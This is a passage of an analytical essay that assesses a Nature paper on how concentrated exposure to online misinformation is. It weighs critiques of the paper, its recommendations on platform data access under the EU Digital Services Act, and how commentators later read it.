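The evidence is strongest for beliefs. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the effects on beliefs as typically very large and those on attitudes as considerably smaller. On intentions and actions, *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites experiments in which climate misinformation made people less likely to sign a petition against global warming and less inclined to lower their carbon footprint. Such experiments measure what happens when a researcher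 shows someone a false claim, but not how often people would have met the claim otherwise or whether the effect would have lasted.

*Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, by Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, describes a study of cable television that is closer to ordinary life. A channel's position in the cable line-up varies more or less at random between American localities. It affects how much people watch the channel but should have no other connection with their behaviour. Researchers used this variation to estimate the effect of unreliable news, and found that watching it reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This is good evidence that unreliable news can change behaviour, but it concerns television, not social media.

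Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree with Ecker and colleagues that nobody should ignore misinformation, and accept that it shapes the particular false beliefs people hold, such as that vaccines cause autism. But they say it does not follow that misinformation causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, deeper problems such as distrust and polarization explain both why people accept false claims and why they behave as they do. A parent who already distrusts doctors might refuse the vaccine even without believing it causes autism, and give another reason.

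In their reply, *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) argue that distrust makes people more likely to believe a false claim, which can then deepen their distrust. They add that a full account has to include these indirect effects, which short experiments usually miss.

The reply is right that a symptom can also be a cause, but this doesn't establish how much behaviour would change if the false claims went away. *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation* argues that if misinformation were merely a symptom, nothing would change if it all disappeared. That position is easy to refute, but Altay and Mercier don't need to hold it. They could accept that beliefs would change and still expect most vaccine refusal to continue.

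*Thinking Clearly About Misinformation* also offers a way to choose between two necessary causes. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but we blame the match, partly because oxygen is everywhere and lit matches are not. By this reasoning, misinformation is the better explanation where false claims are rare and distrust is common, while distrust is the better one where anyone can find the claims but only a few people believe them. So low exposure to misinformation, which Budak and colleagues treat as a reason for calm, could in some cases make misinformation a better explanation of the harm that occurs.

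Persuasion may also be the wrong harm to measure. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues argue in *Misinformation as strategy* (2026) that misinformation also works by weakening shared standards of truth, which leaves people uncertain and distrustful even if they don't believe a particular lie. This is plausible, but distrust has many other sources, and exaggerated warnings about misinformation could be one of them. Budak and colleagues suggest that the mere availability of misinformation might reduce public trust, especially when people overstate the scale of the problem.

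### Politicians, journalists and television

Berger's main objection to the paper is that researchers count the people who see false claims on social media but not those who hear the claims repeated on television. Politicians and journalists are among the heaviest users of social media, and they repeat what they find there. If one of them repeats a false tweet on television, the number of people who saw the tweet is a poor guide to how many heard the claim.

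*Thinking Clearly About Misinformation* describes a similar process, in which several sources feed one misleading story until it reaches news organisations that would never cite those sources. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, made a related point after the X experiment, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Only about 21 percent of American adults use X, but journalists and politicians carry its content into the news, where it can reach people who don't use it.

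Berger is less fair about what the paper claims. He reads it as arguing that online misinformation does not change people's behaviour, whereas Budak and colleagues argue that the evidence for many claims of such an effect is weak. They also discuss politicians and the press, writing that political elites and journalists "often spread viral falsehoods to far larger audiences" than those falsehoods reach directly online, and they call the mainstream media a key mechanism for exposing the public to false claims.

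The disagreement is mostly about where false claims start. Budak and colleagues think they often start with political elites. Berger argues that false claims about COVID vaccines began online and that politicians and media personalities followed, pointing out that Trump once urged people to get vaccinated. But Berger concedes that politicians and television were clearly the biggest factor in the belief that the 2020 election was stolen, so both accounts could be right about different claims.

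Berger's objection still exposes a gap in the paper's reasoning. If television carries online falsehoods to most of their audience, low exposure on social media can't show that social media plays a small part in the harm. But Berger doesn't show that the part is large. Berger cites an estimate that vaccine hesitancy may have killed about 232,000 Americans during the pandemic, and says that online misinformation drove much of that hesitancy. The estimate doesn't separate people who refused the vaccine because of something that began online from people who would have refused it anyway.

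## What did the authors want done, and what happened?

Budak and colleagues end with four recommendations. Platforms and researchers should measure exposure among extremist fringes as well as typical users. Researchers and civil society should look for ways to reduce demand for false content and to discourage politicians and the press from repeating it. Platforms should open their data to outsiders and collaborate with them on experiments, and funders should support research outside the West. The European Union had made access to platform data a legal right before the paper appeared, and researchers have been able to apply for private records since October 2025. But by mid-September 2026 regulators had approved no requests for those records, which would show what heavy users see.

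### Measuring the heaviest users

Averages hide the people who see the most false content, so the authors want figures for the tail of the distribution. They would use these figures to hold platforms accountable for tools, such as subscriptions and the ability to add members to groups, that help people who post false content find an audience and earn money. They don't specify which figures to use.

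One simple option is the top 1 percent's share of all exposure, but that share can fall when the number of heavy users rises, and a platform could present the fall as progress. In the earlier invented example, the ten heaviest of 1,000 users saw 800 false posts each, together 80 percent of the 10,000 posts. If those figures cover one month and ten more people start seeing 800 false posts a month, the number of heavy users doubles, but the top 1 percent's share falls to about 44 percent, because their 8,000 posts are now part of a total of nearly 18,000.

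Counting the users above a threshold avoids this problem. With a threshold of 500 false posts a month, the count in the example rises from 10 to 20. But the threshold is hard to choose, because nobody knows how many false posts it takes to do harm.

Calculating either figure requires a log of what appeared on each user's screen and a judgement about which posts were false. The top 1 percent's share also requires the total for all users, or a very large random sample. Academic panels are usually too small. The survey of Twitter users during the 2016 election had 1,496 respondents, so its top 1 percent was about 15 people. On Facebook, with roughly 233 million American users, the top 1 percent would be 2.3 million. Only the platforms have records on that scale, so they would have to publish the figures or give researchers access to the data. To find out who profits from this audience, researchers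 would also need records of subscriptions and payments.

### Reducing demand and repetition

It is much less clear who should reduce demand, or how. The authors suggest working on the hostile attitudes about gender and race associated with watching extremist YouTube channels, but they don't propose a method. Rothschild told Undark that the existence of this demand is a question of human nature "well beyond my capacity as a researcher to solve". The authors argue that demand matters more than algorithms, but a platform can change its algorithm, and nobody has a comparable way to change what people want.

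Repetition is easier to act on, because an editor can decide not to broadcast a false claim. Politicians have less reason to cooperate, since many of the claims help them. The authors give claims about COVID-19 and supposed voter fraud in 2020 as examples. They also want platforms to get better at stopping falsehoods that start with politicians and the press.

Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, when it announced that it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the USA and adopt Community Notes, a system from X in which users write and rate the corrections. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Meta also shut down systems it had built to reduce the reach of fake news. These changes do not follow from the paper, whose authors want better data to strengthen fact-checking outside the West. Ending the partnerships also makes research harder. The study of vaccine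 links on Facebook, for example, relied on fact-checkers' flags to identify which links were false.

### Opening the data

Researchers' access to platform data was already shrinking when the paper came out. X withdrew free academic access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). CrowdTangle mainly showed likes, shares and comments, which Budak and coauthors consider a poor guide to what people see. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, shows how many views a post received. But it doesn't show whether a thousand false posts reached a thousand different people or the same few repeatedly, so researchers can't use it to identify the small group who see the most misinformation.

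For data too private to publish, the authors suggest the "clean room" model that the USA uses for confidential census records. Approved researchers analyse the records in a secure environment and take away only their results, typically after someone has checked that the results don't identify anyone.

This protects users, but it works better for averages than for results about small groups at the extremes. A table describing forty people in one region who watch extremist videos every day might identify some of them, while a total for millions of users reveals almost nothing about any individual. A privacy check is therefore most likely to block results about the group the authors most want to study. Adding random noise to the figures has the same drawback, because noise that barely changes a national total can badly distort a count of forty. The authors acknowledge difficult trade-offs but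 are confident that secure facilities and privacy-protecting ways of sharing totals can manage the risks.

They cite two American bills as legal models, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and the Social Media Data Act, neither of which had become law. They also cite Article 31 of the draft of the EU's Digital Services Act, which became Article 40 in the final law.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data (Ohme and Seiling 2026, *Finally, Access*). Article 40(12) covers public data, and Article 40(4) covers non-public data such as exposure logs. Researchers would need the second route to measure exposure in the tail. Both apply to services with at least 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

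The Commission has begun to enforce researchers' access to public data. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers inadequate access (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). In December, it found X in breach, partly because the company's procedures for researchers were full of obstacles, and gave it 90 working days to fix them (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

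Meta denies the breach. TikTok argues that loosening its safeguards could conflict with the EU's privacy law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The privacy concern is real, but Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the platforms regularly sell such data to paying customers, which weakens the argument. X rejects about three quarters of requests for public data, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to another post on Bruns's Snurblog. Approval doesn't guarantee usable data, because researchers have found TikTok's interface incomplete and full of bugs.

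Progress on private data has been slower. Applications opened on October 28, 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the application their team submitted that day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected it in February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. The team had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also not justified the data they asked for or shown that they could keep it secure.

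Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they treated the request like a grant application when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security officers. They also warn that researchers who get data may be unable to share it with a journal's reviewers, which would make the findings hard to check.

National regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns wrote on September 16, in notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, that the regulators had approved none. The process was less than eleven months old by then, and some caution is reasonable with records of what individuals read and watch. Researchers must also apply separately for each platform, which makes it harder to follow the same heavy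 users from one site to another.

The authors also want platforms and academics to run field experiments together. Independent boards would review the ethics, and researchers would preregister their studies by publishing their analysis plans before seeing the results. Preregistration makes it harder for a company to influence which findings come out. It would not have stopped Meta from changing its ranking during the 2020 election study, because it only commits researchers to an analysis.

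In July 2026, more than five years after the election, that collaboration produced another study, published in Science Advances. Using live Facebook and Instagram feeds, it found that most users rarely saw sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, and that removing those sources did not measurably change people's beliefs. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), written by one of its researchers, calls these the most rigorous answers yet, but warns that technology companies may use them to exonerate themselves. Low exposure for most users can't clear a platform of responsibility for the rest, which is why Budak and colleagues want experiments that look especially at heavy consumers.

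### Research outside the West

Budak and colleagues expect false and extremist content to make up more of the information people consume outside the USA and Western Europe. Many countries have few reliable news outlets, limited press freedom or little trust in the media. Facebook's Free Basics plan, which subsidises access to the site in poorer countries, may also leave people with fewer other sources of news.

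Platforms put less work into these countries too. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13 percent of that time went to countries other than the USA. That share included Western Europe, so poorer countries must have received even less. By 2021 Facebook offered its services in 110 languages, but had people reviewing content in only 70 and had published its rules in only 50. Software for detecting harmful content is also likely to work less well in languages with little training data.

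These are good reasons to expect more false content, but they don't measure how much there is. The hours a company spends on moderation reflect its effort but don't show how much false content it missed. The authors also expect exposure to be concentrated in a small minority around the world, as in the USA, and say researchers should test this. If they are wrong, the reassurance about typical users won't apply in the countries where they think the risk is greatest.

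Much of the American research also concerns public feeds, whereas people in Brazil and India get a lot of their political content through WhatsApp. Its messages are encrypted and it has no ranked feed, so researchers can't look up what a user saw. Tiago Ventura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment before Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which some WhatsApp users went without the photos and videos that others sent them. These users came across fewer of the false rumours then circulating, but their beliefs became no more accurate and they were no less polarized. This fits the paper's doubts about large effects on opinion, although a few weeks without such content may not undo beliefs people already held.

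European law will help only to a limited extent with this recommendation. Researchers from anywhere may apply for data under Article 40, but only to study risks to the EU. Governments can also make the work dangerous. Some have passed misinformation laws to stop journalists from challenging false claims, and more than 120 journalists have been arrested or imprisoned under such laws since 2016, according to *Misinformed about misinformation*.

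In the USA, research on misinformation has lost public money and political support. The US government spent $267 million on grants focused on misinformation in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, by an estimate that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls cautious. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation announced that it would stop supporting research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. Universities had already come under pressure. In June 2024, the month the paper appeared, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford was closing a leading misinformation research lab after attacks from House Republicans.

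### How people read the paper

Nature printed an opposing comment in the same issue. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) wrote that researchers who combat falsehoods had been attacked as unelected arbiters of truth, and that their work was urgently needed. They thought concern about misinformation in that year's elections was justified because false information can increase polarization and undermine trust in the vote.

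When Undark asked about the comment, Rothschild said it was not necessarily wrong, but "I don't see who they're yelling at". Rothschild thought the two sides were talking past each other. In Rothschild's view, nobody was trying to trivialise misinformation on any large scale, and the authors wanted to fight it in the extreme pockets where it is concentrated.

This is partly right. Budak and coauthors never suggest that researchers should stop studying misinformation, and they ask for more data and money to study it. But the comment and the paper do disagree about polarization. The comment says that false information can increase it, whereas the paper says that nobody has shown social media to be a primary cause of it. Both statements could be true, since false information could increase polarization without social media being a primary cause. The comment goes further than the paper when it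 treats this possible effect as a reason to worry about a whole election, because the size of the effect also depends on how many people see the false claims.

That October, three of the comment's authors continued the argument. *Misinformation is a threat to society* (van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2024) warned that playing down the effects of misinformation could compromise fact-based public debate. This would be unfair as a criticism of Budak and coauthors, given what they ask platforms to do, but it is fairer as a prediction of how other people would use the evidence.

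In the week the paper was published, Platformer's *The misinformation panic may be over* presented it and two other studies as signs that misinformation was a "manageable" problem and smaller than readers might expect. In a passage that Berger quotes, the newsletter also said that political lies seemed to be a smaller problem than people had once feared.

The paper supports the newsletter's phrase "smaller than you might expect" for the typical American user, but not its other claims. The authors don't say that the problem is manageable, and they think platforms can't design effective responses without better data on extremist groups. They are more worried about political lies than the newsletter suggests, since they name politicians and the press as major routes by which falsehoods reach the public. The word "over" is also misleading because it implies that a crisis has passed, while the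 authors argue that average exposure was low all along.

One of the other two studies found that 2,107 of 664,391 registered voters on Twitter, about 0.3 percent, had an outsized role in spreading false and misleading political news. This supports the paper's recommendation to watch a small group closely, but it doesn't show that the group's influence is small.

The Cato Institute's *The Misleading Panic over Misinformation* (2025), by David Inserra, broke most sharply with the recommendations. It cites much of the same evidence as the Nature paper, including the studies of Americans' media diet and of the Russian posts on Twitter. But its main text never mentions Budak and coauthors and takes its outline of the research from an earlier article by Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, so there is little basis for blaming the Nature paper for Inserra's conclusions.

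Those conclusions are nearly the opposite of the paper's. Inserra wants Congress to prohibit most grants and contracts for research on countering misinformation, and wants policymakers to avoid using misinformation as a reason to regulate. Inserra says that the EU has "weaponized" the Digital Services Act to threaten social media companies, whereas Budak and coauthors cite the same law as evidence that privacy and research access can coexist.

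The exposure figures can't settle this dispute. Inserra argues mostly from free speech and the difficulty of defining misleading content, so someone who agrees could oppose government involvement even if exposure were high. Low average exposure is also no reason to stop measuring it, because then nobody would know if it rose. Inserra would still allow private research on misinformation, but without public money, more of that research would depend on the companies whose products it examines.
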